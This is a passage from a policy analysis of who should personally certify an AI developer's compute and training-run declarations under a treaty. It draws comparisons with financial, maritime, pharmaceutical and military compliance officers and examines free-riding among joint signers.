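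The rules give little protection to a representative whose bosses want him to sign something false. The owners can replace him at will, and a more compliant successor can take over as soon as the EPA receives the new certificate.

### Pressure from the chief executive

The main argument against any technical signer is that the signer depends on the chief executive. The chief executive usually sets the head of compute's pay, can dismiss him, and has more to gain than he does from a run that breaks the limits.

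Feng, Ge, Luo and Shevlin (2011) studied a similar problem in *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?* by comparing 75 companies that the SEC had accused of serious accounting manipulation with similar companies that it had not. Finance chiefs at the accused companies risked heavy legal penalties, yet their shares and options gave them no more to gain from a higher share price than their counterparts had. The accused companies' chief executives did have more to gain than their counterparts, and also had more power within the company, as judged by signs such as also chairing the board. Feng and colleagues concluded that the finance chiefs had mostly given in to pressure, and the SEC's descriptions of the cases supported this.

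The study infers the pressure from pay and power, because nobody recorded the conversations. The SEC's descriptions may also be skewed towards the finance chiefs' account, since a subordinate who cooperates with investigators has good reason to blame his boss. And the sample contains only companies that the SEC caught, so it omits chief executives who pressed their finance chiefs successfully and escaped notice, as well as those whose finance chiefs refused.

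Junior staff can give in to their superiors even when they know they are doing wrong. Betty Vinson, an accountant at WorldCom, planned to resign after her superiors had her make false entries in the accounts. The finance chief persuaded her to stay, and she continued to make false entries. She later went to prison.

Much of this applies to a head of compute, who also supplies figures that depend partly on estimates and answers to someone with a strong interest in how they turn out. Founders run several of the leading AI developers, so the kind of powerful chief executive described in the study is common among them. A head of compute may also be more isolated than a finance chief at a listed company, who regularly meets the outside auditor and the board's audit committee, because the head of compute may have no such contacts.

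In other ways the head of compute is better placed than a finance chief to resist pressure from the chief executive. A finance chief can sometimes change reported profit by altering one assumption, but a hidden cluster leaves electricity bills and delivery records, some of them with outside companies, so a chief executive who wanted to hide one would need more accomplices. Good infrastructure engineers can also find another job quickly, although shares they would forfeit by leaving may keep them in place. Shareholdings also weaken the comparison with the study, because some technical officers are co-founders with large stakes, as Anthropic's chief compute officer is, and might want to hide a training run without any pressure from above.

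### A right to refuse and a senior co-signer

The law could protect an officer who refuses to sign. SB 1047 barred developers from retaliating against employees, including corporate officers, who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about violations, but it did not mention officers who simply declined to sign. California's Labor Code already protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, and the bill left that protection in place. But an officer who merely doubts the figures may be unable to show that signing would have been illegal. An implementing law should therefore protect a refusal based on reasonable doubt, even if the declaration later proves correct.

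The protection would work better if the regulator learned immediately that a technical officer had refused to sign. SB 1047 allowed the CTO or anyone more senior to sign, so if the CTO had refused, the chief executive could have signed instead and the Attorney General might never have known. A technical officer who refuses should have to send the regulator their reasons, and anyone who signs in their place should have to read those reasons first. If the company dismisses or demotes the officer within a year, it should have to prove that the refusal was not the cause.

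Even then, a court may take years to compensate the officer, and few people would choose a lawsuit over a quiet compromise with their boss. With a right to refuse, a nervous officer might also decline to sign every quarter, and an ambitious one might threaten to do so when he wants a pay rise. Requiring the officer to name the figure he doubts and the record that would resolve the doubt should discourage both. The company would still have to file its declaration on time, with the disputed figure marked.

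The other remedy is to make the chief executive sign as well. He could certify that he gave the technical signer access to every site and record requested, and did not tell the signer to leave anything out. Like parts of a Sarbanes-Oxley certification, this statement would concern only his own conduct. If a chief executive did order an omission, legislators could adapt a penalty from the FRONTIER Act, which provides up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a breach of an emergency order against a developer.

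A second signature makes it riskier for the chief executive to apply pressure but does not prevent it. Sarbanes-Oxley required both the chief executive and the finance chief to sign, yet HealthSouth's finance chief, Weston Smith, certified a false report and went to the authorities only months later.

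## A dedicated treaty compliance officer as signer

A developer could also have a treaty compliance officer sign, someone who neither builds models nor buys chips. The officer would spend most of his time making sure the declaration was correct, and he would earn no bonus for releasing a model or keeping the chips in use. No AI developer needs such an officer yet, so any description of the post has to be based on what the certification requires and on similar posts in other industries.

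The officer would need to be able to read the compute inventory and the run register without asking the heads of compute or research for copies. He would also need the records behind them, such as scheduler logs, cloud invoices, electricity readings and subsidiaries' leases. An officer who received every lease and could question any engineer would have a fair chance of finding the robotics division's building at Larkfield and learning what its chips were for.

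The officer would need expert staff, because a lawyer working alone could not tell whether the chips ran at 40 or 42 per cent of capacity. The staff should include at least an infrastructure engineer, someone who has trained large models, and an accountant who can trace cloud contracts through subsidiaries. Ten people at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year. At $3 per chip-hour, Larkfield's 100,000 chips cost about $2.6 billion a year, so the office would add about 0.2 per cent to that cost. Finding engineers may be harder than paying them, because those who can check a large training run can usually get jobs training models.

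The officer should be able to write to the outside directors and to the national authority, the government body that receives the declarations, without a manager's permission. He might also have the power to halt a run for a short time. A 48-hour halt to Larkfield's unidentified 33,000-chip job would cost about $4.8 million in idle chips. Engineers regularly save large models during training, so the run could resume close to where it stopped. Two days would give a board committee time to meet and decide what to do next. If the officer had unlimited power to stop runs, he would be making business decisions he has little training for, and the company would have a strong reason to appoint someone who would never use that power.

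### Ships, air bases and medicine factories

Shipping companies have had to appoint a "designated person ashore" (DPA) since the International Safety Management (ISM) Code became mandatory in 1998. *The role of a DPA White Paper* (2020), from the marine surveyors' institute IIMS, traces the Code to concern in the 1980s about poor management of ships. The best-known failure was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left port with its bow doors open in 1987 and capsized, killing 193 people. Captains had asked for warning lights to show whether the doors were shut, but managers ashore had dismissed the idea.

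The company chooses the designated person. Britain's maritime agency, the MCA, noted that its regulations did not specify who this should be or what qualifications they needed, though it expected the person to have experience running ships. The International Maritime Organization has published guidance on the necessary training and experience, according to *IMO guidance*, a page from Australia's maritime regulator, AMSA.

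Under the International Safety Management Code, a shipping company's designated person monitors safety and pollution prevention on each ship and has direct access to top management. The ship's master keeps the final decision on board, and the flag state or an organisation acting for it, rather than the designated person, certifies the ship. The Code sets no penalty for the designated person, whose liability therefore depends on national law. Direct access to management matters most after an accident, because an owner who received a written warning can hardly claim not to have known of the danger. A treaty compliance officer's memo to the chief executive would have the same effect, and might help a prosecutor more than the officer's signature on the certification.

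The US Air Force already has treaty compliance officers. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Treaties and Agreements* (2026), the commander of a base names the officer, who reports directly to the commander on treaty matters. If headquarters pays for the post, treaty work must come first, and the command above the base cannot move or reclassify the post without headquarters' agreement. The officers take refresher courses every year and join practice inspections. Where there are too few funded posts, one full-time officer covers several units, much as one officer at a developer might cover several data centres.

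The instruction also covers contractors at the Air Force's research laboratories and others whose contracts bind them to its rules. Every three years, headquarters must run a practice chemical weapons inspection at a government-owned, contractor-operated site.

The officers on the bases help their commanders comply, but much more senior officials certify compliance. The Department of Defense's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2020) provides for a treaty manager, who chairs a compliance review group of lawyers, policy staff and the military where one is necessary. As chair, this specialist analyses whether a planned activity is consistent with the treaty, makes a recommendation and passes on any dissenting views. An under secretary with authority over the programmes certifies that the activity complies and answers for the result.

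Pentagon organisations must also seek clearance before they start anything that reasonably raises a question of compliance, and they must ask if they are unsure whether they need it. A developer could adopt the same rule for training. If the treaty's threshold were 10^26 operations, a team planning a run of 9 × 10^25 would have to consult the treaty compliance officer before anyone reserved chips, because a few extra weeks of reinforcement learning could take the run over the threshold.

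The Pentagon example is less useful for predicting how the officer would cope with pressure. A base commander does not lose customers by obeying a treaty, and the directive contains no personal penalty for a treaty manager who gives bad advice.

The Qualified Person in the European Union's medicines industry is the closest of the three to a signer. A 2001 directive requires every manufacturer to have at least one. He normally needs a degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and two years' experience in a licensed factory. Before a batch of medicine goes on sale, he certifies in a register that the factory made and checked it according to the law and the product's licence. The manufacturer must give him the facilities he needs, and must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces him unexpectedly.

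A Qualified Person can rely on other people's tests and on audits of other factories, as a treaty compliance officer would rely on sub-certifications. The company cannot lawfully sell a batch until a Qualified Person has certified it, so it cannot simply ignore a refusal. Member states enforce his duties through administrative measures or a professional code, and may suspend him once proceedings against him begin. Because a suspension would still apply if he changed employers, he has a reason to resist pressure from his current one.

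Most runs would already have happened by the time an officer certified compliance with the treaty, so refusing to sign could not prevent a violation. The Qualified Person's power would therefore transfer best to a clearance before a covered run starts. The medicines industry also has standard laboratory tests and a large profession to recruit from. Treaty compliance officers for AI would start with neither, so governments would probably have to set up training, as the Air Force has done.

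### The dispute at swap dealers

American financial regulators have already debated whether chief compliance officers should sign certifications. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every swap dealer, a firm that trades certain derivatives with customers, to appoint a chief compliance officer who prepares and signs an annual compliance report. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most of these firms, allows either that officer or the chief executive to certify the report under penalty of law (17 CFR 3.3).

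The CFTC's first draft of the rule would have required compliance chiefs to "ensure compliance". The National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, replied that this was impracticable and that firms would struggle to keep people willing to do the job, as the CFTC recorded in 2012. Newedge, a broker, worried that executives might spend less time on the rules and care less about them if the compliance chief took over responsibility. The Commission changed the duty to taking "reasonable steps to ensure compliance".

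Firms were still worried about liability six years later. The CFTC's *Chief Compliance Officer Duties and Annual Report Requirements for Futures Commission Merchants* (2018) added the words "in all material respects" to the certification, so that a trivial mistake would not make it false. It also accepted that a compliance chief cannot have "sole and complete responsibility" for a firm's compliance. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, complained that several of the proposed changes would make compliance chiefs less accountable.

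The SEC faced the same argument over security-based swaps, the part of the swaps market it regulates. Three trade associations wanted the chief executive or another senior officer to certify instead of the compliance chief. If the compliance chief had to certify, they wanted the chief executive to certify too. Another commenter wanted the compliance chief to certify with no right to qualify the report, according to the SEC's 2016 account.

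The SEC's final rule resembles the CFTC's. The eCFR's *Designation of chief compliance officer for security-based swap dealers* requires the compliance chief to sign the report, but lets either the chief or the senior officer certify that it is accurate. The SEC said that a compliance chief "cannot be a guarantor" of the firm's conduct. It noted that business staff have the power to make business decisions, and said it would not generally expect to punish a compliance chief for failing to supervise them.

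In a third arrangement, the chief executive of a brokerage firm certifies each year that the firm has compliance processes in place, and states that he has consulted the chief compliance officer. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, requires this in its rule *Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes*.

As under SB 1047, letting either of two officers sign would allow one with doubts to leave the other to certify without the national authority knowing. The implementing law should therefore specify which officer signs. It should also define a material error by its size. The forgotten site with 5,000 chips could hide a covered run in a single quarter if the threshold is 10^25 operations, but not by itself if the threshold is 10^26.

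### Certifications for the Justice Department

In March 2022 Kenneth Polite, then head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, said he had asked prosecutors to consider requiring certifications from compliance chiefs as part of settlements with companies. Near the end of a settlement's term, the chief executive and the compliance chief would both certify that the company's compliance programme was reasonably designed and working. Polite had been a compliance chief at the power company Entergy.

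The first well-known case was Glencore, a mining and commodity trading group. In May 2022 it agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion to settle American cases over bribery and price manipulation. Its chief executive and chief compliance officer would have to certify its compliance programme before the agreements ended, and a knowingly false certification could be a crime.

Defence lawyers and compliance officers objected that the policy put compliance chiefs at legal risk without giving them more control over the business. They warned that an honest misjudgement about whether a compliance programme worked could later look like a lie, a concern similar to that of SB 1047's critics. Some also feared that good compliance officers would avoid companies with a criminal record, which need them most.

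Polite replied that he wanted to strengthen compliance chiefs. A company that needs its compliance chief's signature has to give him the information he asks for and listen to his concerns, or he can refuse to sign. Officials also stressed that an honest mistake is not a crime. Both points are fair, but they help an officer only if he can safely refuse. He is better protected if the chief executive signs the same document, because a chief executive cannot easily blame the compliance chief for a programme they both certified.

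It is unclear how often prosecutors still ask for these certifications in 2026. In May 2025 the Criminal Division told prosecutors to use outside monitors more sparingly and to consider ending some settlements early, but that instruction did not withdraw the certifications. No statute requires them, so prosecutors can leave them out of a settlement without announcing a change. There is also little evidence of their effect, because the first ones fell due only about three years after the policy began. A treaty duty would need to be in the implementing law so that a change of prosecutors could not quietly end it.

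### Penalty without power

The strongest case against making the treaty compliance officer the signer is that he could become a scapegoat. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive and head of compute hide a cluster and give the officer forged records. The officer signs, and inspectors find the cluster. His is the only name on the false certification, even though other people had the authority to order the building opened and he did not.

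Able candidates who foresee this may turn the job down, leaving it to people with fewer choices. Others may take it and protect themselves by attaching so many reservations that the national authority learns nothing from the certification. The National Futures Association's 2012 warning was a prediction that is hard to test. Swap dealers have filled the posts because the law requires them to, but that doesn't show who turned the job down.

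Thomas Haider's case shows that a compliance officer with the power to stop misconduct can face a personal penalty for not using it. Haider was the compliance chief of MoneyGram, a money transfer company. Fraudsters had used its outlets to collect money from victims. In 2014 the US Treasury's financial crimes agency sought a $1 million penalty from him personally. It said he had failed to use his authority to cut off outlets he had reason to suspect. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transfer companies.

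The agency argued that Haider had neglected to use a power he held, so his case does not fit the scapegoat objection, which concerns powerless officers. But if a treaty compliance officer can halt a run, a regulator can punish him for not halting it. Giving him more authority makes a penalty fairer but also more likely. Some candidates would prefer a weaker post for that reason, so the law should limit the officer's liability to cases where he knew of a serious discrepancy or skipped a required check that would have revealed it.

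A compliance officer, like the head of compute, would face pressure from above, and the usual remedy is to make the officer hard to dismiss. The CFTC lets either the board or the senior officer remove a compliance chief, and in 2012 it rejected a proposal to let the chief address the board before being removed. The SEC requires a majority of the board to approve the chief's removal and pay, because the chief may have to review the senior officer's conduct and so should not depend on that officer for the job. The SEC rejected some commenters' request that only independent directors vote, a rule that Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement imposed for its compliance officers.

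A board majority is weak protection at a company whose founder can replace the directors. Requiring the national authority's consent to dismiss the officer would be stronger protection, but if the authority insisted on keeping an officer who then missed a hidden run, it would share the blame and might be slow to admit the mistake. It would also have to settle ordinary complaints about his competence. A better rule would leave the decision to the outside directors and require 30 days' notice to the authority, which could interview the officer before he left. For serious misconduct, the company could suspend him at once and explain why.

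Management can also sideline an officer without dismissing him, by reassigning his engineers or giving him other work. A protected budget would help prevent this, as would a limit on extra duties like the Air Force's. SEC rules require the compliance report to describe the money and staff set aside for compliance, including any material deficiencies. The CFTC noted in 2018 that such figures may be most useful as a trend over several years, which can show a regulator that staff numbers are falling.

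An AI law could go further and set the office's minimum budget as a share of the developer's spending on compute, for example 0.2 per cent. The minimum would then rise with that spending, which could help the office keep up with the chips it has to count. A small developer would also need a fixed minimum. The officer would still need a legal right to the records, because money would not make a hostile research team answer questions.

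The right to qualify the certification is probably worth more than either of these protections. An officer who can only sign without reservation or refuse must choose between certifying a statement he doubts and openly fighting his employer. With a right to qualify, he could state that the robotics division had denied his staff access to a building with about 8,000 chips, and certify the rest of the declaration. The authority would know where to send an inspector, and nobody could later accuse the officer of hiding the gap.

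The risk is that an officer signs defensively, listing the same dozen reservations every quarter until the authority stops reading them. Each reservation should therefore name the missing record, as a technical officer's refusal should, and state the largest number of operations the gap could conceal. If the same reservation appeared in two consecutive declarations, the authority could inspect the site. Management would then have a reason to resolve reservations, and an officer who listed unfounded ones would soon have to explain them to inspectors.

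The SEC has changed its mind about whether officers also need protection from threats and deception. The CFTC decided in 2012 that a ban on coercing compliance chiefs was unnecessary, and the SEC left one out of its 2016 rule. In 2023 the SEC adopted one. Staff of a firm that deals in security-based swaps may not coerce, mislead or manipulate its compliance chief, according to *SEC Adopts Security-Based Swap Anti-Fraud Rules*. An AI law that made it an offence to mislead a signer would likewise cover whoever forged Larkfield's records.

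With these protections, it would be fair to punish a treaty compliance officer for lying about his own checks. He could certify which records his staff compared, what they found and how many operations they could not explain. It would still be unfair to make him alone guarantee that no undeclared run took place, because his colleagues can keep things from him and he cannot dismiss them.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

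Anthropic has had an internal post with some of these features. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models, assigned a Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the company followed it. The officer approved training and release decisions together with the chief executive, reviewed major contracts, and oversaw the resources for carrying out the policy. Staff could report suspected breaches anonymously to the officer, who had to tell the board promptly about any that posed a material risk. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to directors instead. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so the officer's duties may now differ.

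Anthropic's own policy gave this officer more authority on paper than a compliance chief at a swap dealer has, because he helped decide whether a model went ahead. But the company could rewrite or abolish the post, and he faced no special legal penalty for a false statement. His work concerned what models could do and how well the company protected them, and he had no duty to count chips or reconcile operations.

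In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Kaplan knew the models well and was senior enough for colleagues to take his objections seriously. He also helped lead the research that the policy restrained, and as a co-founder he had a large stake in the company's commercial success. If he became treaty compliance officer, he would have to clear covered runs that his colleagues had proposed, and then certify the register that recorded them.

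Financial regulators have mostly tolerated such double roles. The SEC let compliance chiefs hold other jobs, provided the firm managed any conflict. The CFTC saw a potential conflict in appointing a firm's general counsel as compliance chief, but allowed it if the firm kept the two jobs clearly apart. It added that attorney-client privilege should not cover the compliance reports, since it could keep them from the regulator. An AI law should be stricter about officers who also hold jobs in research or compute, because the officer has to compare those two departments' records. It could let a small developer share an officer with another company, much as the Air Force shares one among several units, so that no developer has to give the job to its own head of research.

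## One signer, joint signers or a split by domain

No candidate combines detailed knowledge of the chips and training runs with authority over the whole company. Legislators may therefore want more than one signature on a declaration, and they could arrange the signatures in three ways.

With a single signer, one officer certifies the whole declaration and collects sub-certifications from the people below him. In a joint certification, two or more officers each certify all of it. In a split by domain, each officer certifies only his own part, so the head of compute might certify the compute inventory and the head of research the run register.

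A single signer cannot rely on another signer to check the facts, and a regulator knows whom to question. But a manager who wants to hide a training run has to deceive or bully only one person. Under a joint certification, the manager would have to deceive or bully every signer, although each could later claim to have relied on the others. Splitting the certification by domain is fairer to the signers, because each certifies only matters they should know about, but some facts may fall outside every signer's domain.

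Joint certification also lets any one of the signers delay a filing. Suppose each signer has a 5 per cent chance in any quarter of refusing to sign over a doubt that turns out to be unfounded. A company with one signer would face such a refusal about once in five years, and a company with three would face one about every 21 months. The higher rate is tolerable if the company can file on time with the disputed figure marked.

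### Why signers leave the checking to each other

An officer who shares a penalty has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a week spent checking subsidiaries' leases would cost a signer $30,000 in time and effort and make a false declaration 2 percentage points less likely. The fine for a false declaration is $3 million, and the company may not reimburse it. The check would save a single signer $60,000 on average, which is more than it costs, so he would make it. If three signers split the fine equally, the check would save each of them only $20,000. None of them would make it, even though it would save the three $60,000 in total.

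Economists call this free-riding. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proposed that an outsider run the team's incentives without having to make them "balance the budget". In the example, the state, as the outsider, would fine each signer the full $3 million and collect $9 million for one false declaration. The check would again be worth $60,000 to any signer who expected the others to skip it. An implementing law should therefore set a separate penalty for each signer, not a single sum for them to divide.

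Holmstrom's remedy works for people who care only about their average gain or loss. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that it does not generally work for people who dislike risk, which probably includes most officers facing a $3 million fine. The paper also examined a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one team member when the result is bad. In theory, this contract can work in more cases than any other scheme that balances the budget, but no court could fine two of Larkfield's signers and spare the third for no reason.

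Border's *Moral hazard in teams* sets out the standard model, in which an outsider can observe only the team's joint output, so rewards can depend only on that. A regulator has the simpler option of requiring each signer to record his own checks. It can then fine the officer who never asked for the leases and spare the one who read them.

Even if each signer faces the full penalty, each may hope that another will do the work. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) models a group in which one member's effort is enough to benefit everyone. Each member would rather leave the effort to someone else, but they all lose if nobody acts. Three signers who each know that somebody should call the robotics division about its building are in roughly this position.

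The risk that nobody makes a check depends on how much effort it takes. Suppose the burden of that effort is a fifth of what each signer would lose if nobody made the check. A single signer would always make it. With three signers, let q be the chance that any one of them leaves it to the others. A signer gains by making the check only if the chance that both colleagues leave it, q², is more than 0.2. In equilibrium q² equals 0.2, so q is about 0.45 and the chance that nobody makes the check, q³, is about 9 per cent. For two signers the figure is 4 per cent and for five it is 13 per cent. *Let George Do It* explains that, in this model, a larger group is more likely to end up with no volunteer.

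Real groups seem to do somewhat better. Diekmann linked his model to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described in 1968. In their experiment, students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before it ended. The share fell to 62 per cent among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31 per cent among those who thought four others were. But if five listeners decide independently and each has a 31 per cent chance of acting, at least one will act about 84 per cent of the time, almost the same as for a lone listener. Later experiments have also mostly found that people volunteer less in larger groups, but not that larger groups fail more often.

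Company officers can talk to each other and agree who will call the robotics division. A law can also reduce the work of checking. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the burden on each volunteer falls as more people volunteer, and if that burden is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to succeed. A compliance office could make every signer's check easier by gathering the leases, invoices and logs into one file, but all the signers would then be relying on the same file.

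### What extra signatures are worth

Suppose that Larkfield has left a covered run out of its declaration. The chief executive would notice with a chance of 0.3, the head of compute with a chance of 0.7 and the head of research with a chance of 0.8. (The figures are invented, since nobody has measured such chances at an AI developer.) If the three chances are independent, the chance that at least one officer notices is

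1 − 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.96.

The head of research alone would miss 20 violations in 100, and the three together would miss about four.

If each officer counts on the others and looks less hard, and each chance falls by a third as a result, the chances become 0.2, 0.47 and 0.53. The joint figure falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.53 × 0.47, or about 0.80. The whole gain is lost, and Larkfield needs three busy people to do what the head of research could do alone.

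The calculation also assumes that one officer's ignorance says nothing about another's. In practice all three might rely on the same forged log. Suppose that in 15 violations out of 100, the culprits have kept the run out of every record that the signers use, so none of them can notice it. Each officer's overall chance stays the same as before, which means that he does better on the other 85. The chance that at least one of them notices is then:

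| | Full effort | A third less effort |
|---|---|---|
| The officers' chances are independent | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 15 violations in 100 are hidden from all of them | 0.84 | 0.74 |

When both problems are present, three signers do worse than a conscientious head of research signing alone. In the extreme case, the other two notice only what the head of research would have noticed anyway, and their signatures add nothing even if they make a full effort.

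Officers who look at different evidence, as the heads of compute and research would with the robotics division's building, can do better than the first calculation suggests. If each tended to notice what the others missed, the joint figure could exceed 0.96. A second signature is therefore most useful when the second signer has his own source of information, such as invoices sent directly by the cloud suppliers.

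These figures cover only whether an officer notices a violation, and an officer who notices one may still sign. Joint certification helps because any signer can refuse, but it will not help much if one signer can dismiss the others.

### A gap between two true statements

A split by domain avoids much of the free-riding, because no signer can leave their part to a colleague. But it can allow a violation that spans the domains, even when every signer truthfully describes their own part of it.

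Suppose that for one quarter two Larkfield officers each sign a truthful certification. The head of compute certifies that the chips performed 3.1 × 10^26 operations. The head of research certifies a list of uses that adds up to 2.4 × 10^26. The list covers everything his own organisation ran, plus the computing used for customers' requests, and it includes a new model at 0.5 × 10^26.

The missing 0.7 × 10^26 operations went into the same model. After the researchers had finished with it, Larkfield's product group trained it further with reinforcement learning, and the scheduler labelled the work as serving. Training the model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, above a treaty threshold of 10^26. Neither officer had made a false statement of fact, because the head of compute had certified only the amount of computation, not its purpose, and the head of research had certified only his own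 organisation's work.

A regulator who received both figures could subtract one from the other and ask about the difference. Whether this check works depends on what the law requires the head of compute to certify. If he had to certify only the number of chips, Larkfield could claim that they had run at 31 per cent of capacity instead of 40, and the gap would disappear. A smaller gap might not attract attention. An unexplained 0.1 × 10^26 would look like an ordinary estimation error at Larkfield, but it could push a model listed at 0.95 × 10^26 over the threshold.

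One way to close the gap is to require a signer from every department. Orthofix, a maker of medical devices, accepted this requirement in a 2012 settlement with American health-care regulators. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the settlement named certain executives as signers and required enough others that each relevant business unit, department or function had a "certifying officer or employee".

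Such a clause would make the head of Larkfield's product group sign too, but he would certify 0.7 × 10^26 operations and the head of research 0.5 × 10^26. Each figure is below the threshold, and nobody would have certified the total for the model. A split by domain therefore also needs someone to sign for the reconciliation for the whole company and for the cumulative total for each model, whichever group trained it.

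### What the company knows and what its officers know

American courts have a doctrine for companies whose employees each know part of the truth. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeal court in Boston. Banks had to report any cash withdrawal of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, cashed two to four cheques at once with a teller, each for less than $10,000, and received a single sum of more than that. The bank did not report these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

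The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeal court disagreed, calling the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a company that divides knowledge among departments. It upheld all 31 convictions.

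On this reasoning, a prosecutor could argue that Larkfield knew its model had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, because the researchers knew about 0.5 × 10^26 and the product group knew about the rest. The prosecutor would still have to show that the company broke the law wilfully. In the bank's case, the jury could infer wilfulness from "flagrant organizational indifference", which it could judge by how the bank had informed its staff about the rule, checked that they followed it and responded to warnings. Larkfield might reply that it was not indifferent, because it made senior officers certify its figures.

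The case is also weaker support than it first appears for combining pieces of knowledge that were each innocent on their own. A former teller testified that one head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately didn't file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury may have convicted on that evidence without combining what different employees knew. Some federal courts have since refused to infer a company's intent to defraud by combining facts that different employees knew separately.

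A prosecutor cannot use the doctrine against an individual. The jury that convicted the bank acquitted the two head tellers charged with aiding the offence. The law attributes an employee's knowledge to the company but not to his colleagues, so if Larkfield's two signers were honest, a court could punish only the company. A split that left nobody responsible for the totals would bring back the problem that personal certification is meant to solve.

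Legislators could make it harder for signers to claim ignorance by requiring them to read each other's statements before signing. After seeing the figure of 3.1 × 10^26, the head of research would know that his list left 0.7 × 10^26 unexplained. If he signed without asking about the gap, a prosecutor would have evidence of what he himself knew and would not need to combine his knowledge with anyone else's.

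### The top executive and the specialist

New York now requires two officers, rather than one, to certify that a bank, insurer or other financial company complies with the state's cybersecurity rule. Under the original 2017 rule, the company could choose which senior officer signed, such as the chief information security officer or the chief financial officer, according to *Cybersecurity*, a guide by the law firm Lewis Brisbois. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) requires both the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer to sign.

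They sign one of two documents by 15 April each year. In the first, they certify that the company materially complied with the rule in the previous calendar year, and the company must have enough documentation to show it. In the second, they admit that the company did not comply, list the sections it breached, describe how far it fell short, and give a timetable for repairs or confirm that they are complete. The company must keep the supporting records for five years.

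The second document makes joint certification easier to operate, much as a right to qualify the certification would help a treaty compliance officer. If the security chief finds a serious failure, he and the chief executive can both lawfully sign that document. An AI developer that discovered an unlisted cluster a week before the deadline could use a similar form. A company might use it every year and never finish the repairs, but when the Department sets a penalty, it must consider repeated violations and any failure to correct problems that its examiners had already raised.

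The rule does not divide the statement between the signers, so the chief executive certifies technical controls that he may not understand. It also sets no special penalty for individual signers. Before the amendment, the Department had penalised companies for improper certifications. In 2022 the cruise operator Carnival paid $5 million and the eye care insurer EyeMed paid $4.5 million to settle cases that also involved security failures.

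It is hard to tell whether the second signature has improved compliance, because the same amendment tightened many of the underlying requirements, and either change could reduce security failures. The last of the tightened requirements took effect only on 1 November 2025, according to ComplianceForge, a company that sells compliance documents.

The privacy settlement that Facebook, now Meta, reached with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2019 requires certifications from both the chief executive and one or more designated compliance officers. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), they certify every quarter that the company has the required privacy programme and knows of no material breach of the programme's requirements that it has not corrected or disclosed. Once a year they certify compliance with the whole order. The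 order names Mark Zuckerberg as the executive who must sign for as long as he is chief executive or president. If two people later share the top job, both must sign.

Zuckerberg cannot dismiss these officers, and a false certification exposes him and them to civil and criminal penalties, as the FTC explained when it announced the settlement. The FTC also said the signers certify "independently".

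The two signers draw on overlapping information, which makes them less independent. The order allows each signer to rely only on his own knowledge, sub-certifications from the staff who run the programme, and certain internal reports. Both can use the same sub-certifications, and the chief executive reads a summary of a quarterly report that the compliance officers themselves deliver. If the staff below them hide something, both signers are therefore likely to miss it.

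The list also protects the chief executive more than the FTC suggested at the time. James Kohm, the head of its enforcement unit, told NPR (2019) that there was "no ostrich defense". But if Zuckerberg read a clean summary and clean sub-certifications, and knew nothing to the contrary, he would have done what the order requires of him. Such a list is fair to an honest signer because he knows in advance what counts as enough. An AI law that copied it should add at least one source from outside the signers' chain of command.

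Under the Facebook order, an independent outside assessor reviews the privacy programme every two years and may not base any finding primarily on management's assertions. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of failing to comply fully with the order, citing weaknesses the assessor had found. The company disputed this. The FTC sought new restrictions on the company but did not bring a case against the people who had signed the certifications.

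### Health-care companies' department heads

Managers' certifications in American health-care integrity agreements are a working example of a split by domain. A company accepts such an agreement so that the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) will not seek to exclude it from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal programmes, according to the office's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs*.

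The HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) with Modern Nuclear requires annual certifications from managers. The president, the chief executive and any other people the inspector general chooses must each certify that, to the best of their knowledge, their own division or department complies with the agreement and with federal health programme rules. They must also confirm that they have been trained on those rules and that ensuring compliance is part of their job. Signers must note any exceptions in writing below the certification, and anyone who cannot certify must explain why.

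These terms reduce several problems with joint certification. A department head who has signed a statement that compliance was his job cannot say he thought it was somebody else's. He can also report a problem in his own department without judging the whole company. Some clauses collected in Law Insider's *Common use of Management Certifications Clause in Contracts* go further and specify which reports a manager must review and which sub-certifications he must obtain before he signs.

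Under the Modern Nuclear agreement, each manager is to use sources from his own area, such as departmental statistics and conversations with his staff. That is sensible for a billing department, but at Larkfield it would reproduce the gap between research and the product group, because neither head would need to look at the other's records. The agreement partly makes up for this with a compliance committee, where the heads of departments such as billing, finance and information technology meet at least quarterly. The board's yearly resolution also covers the whole company, but it would not give a regulator the total for a particular model.

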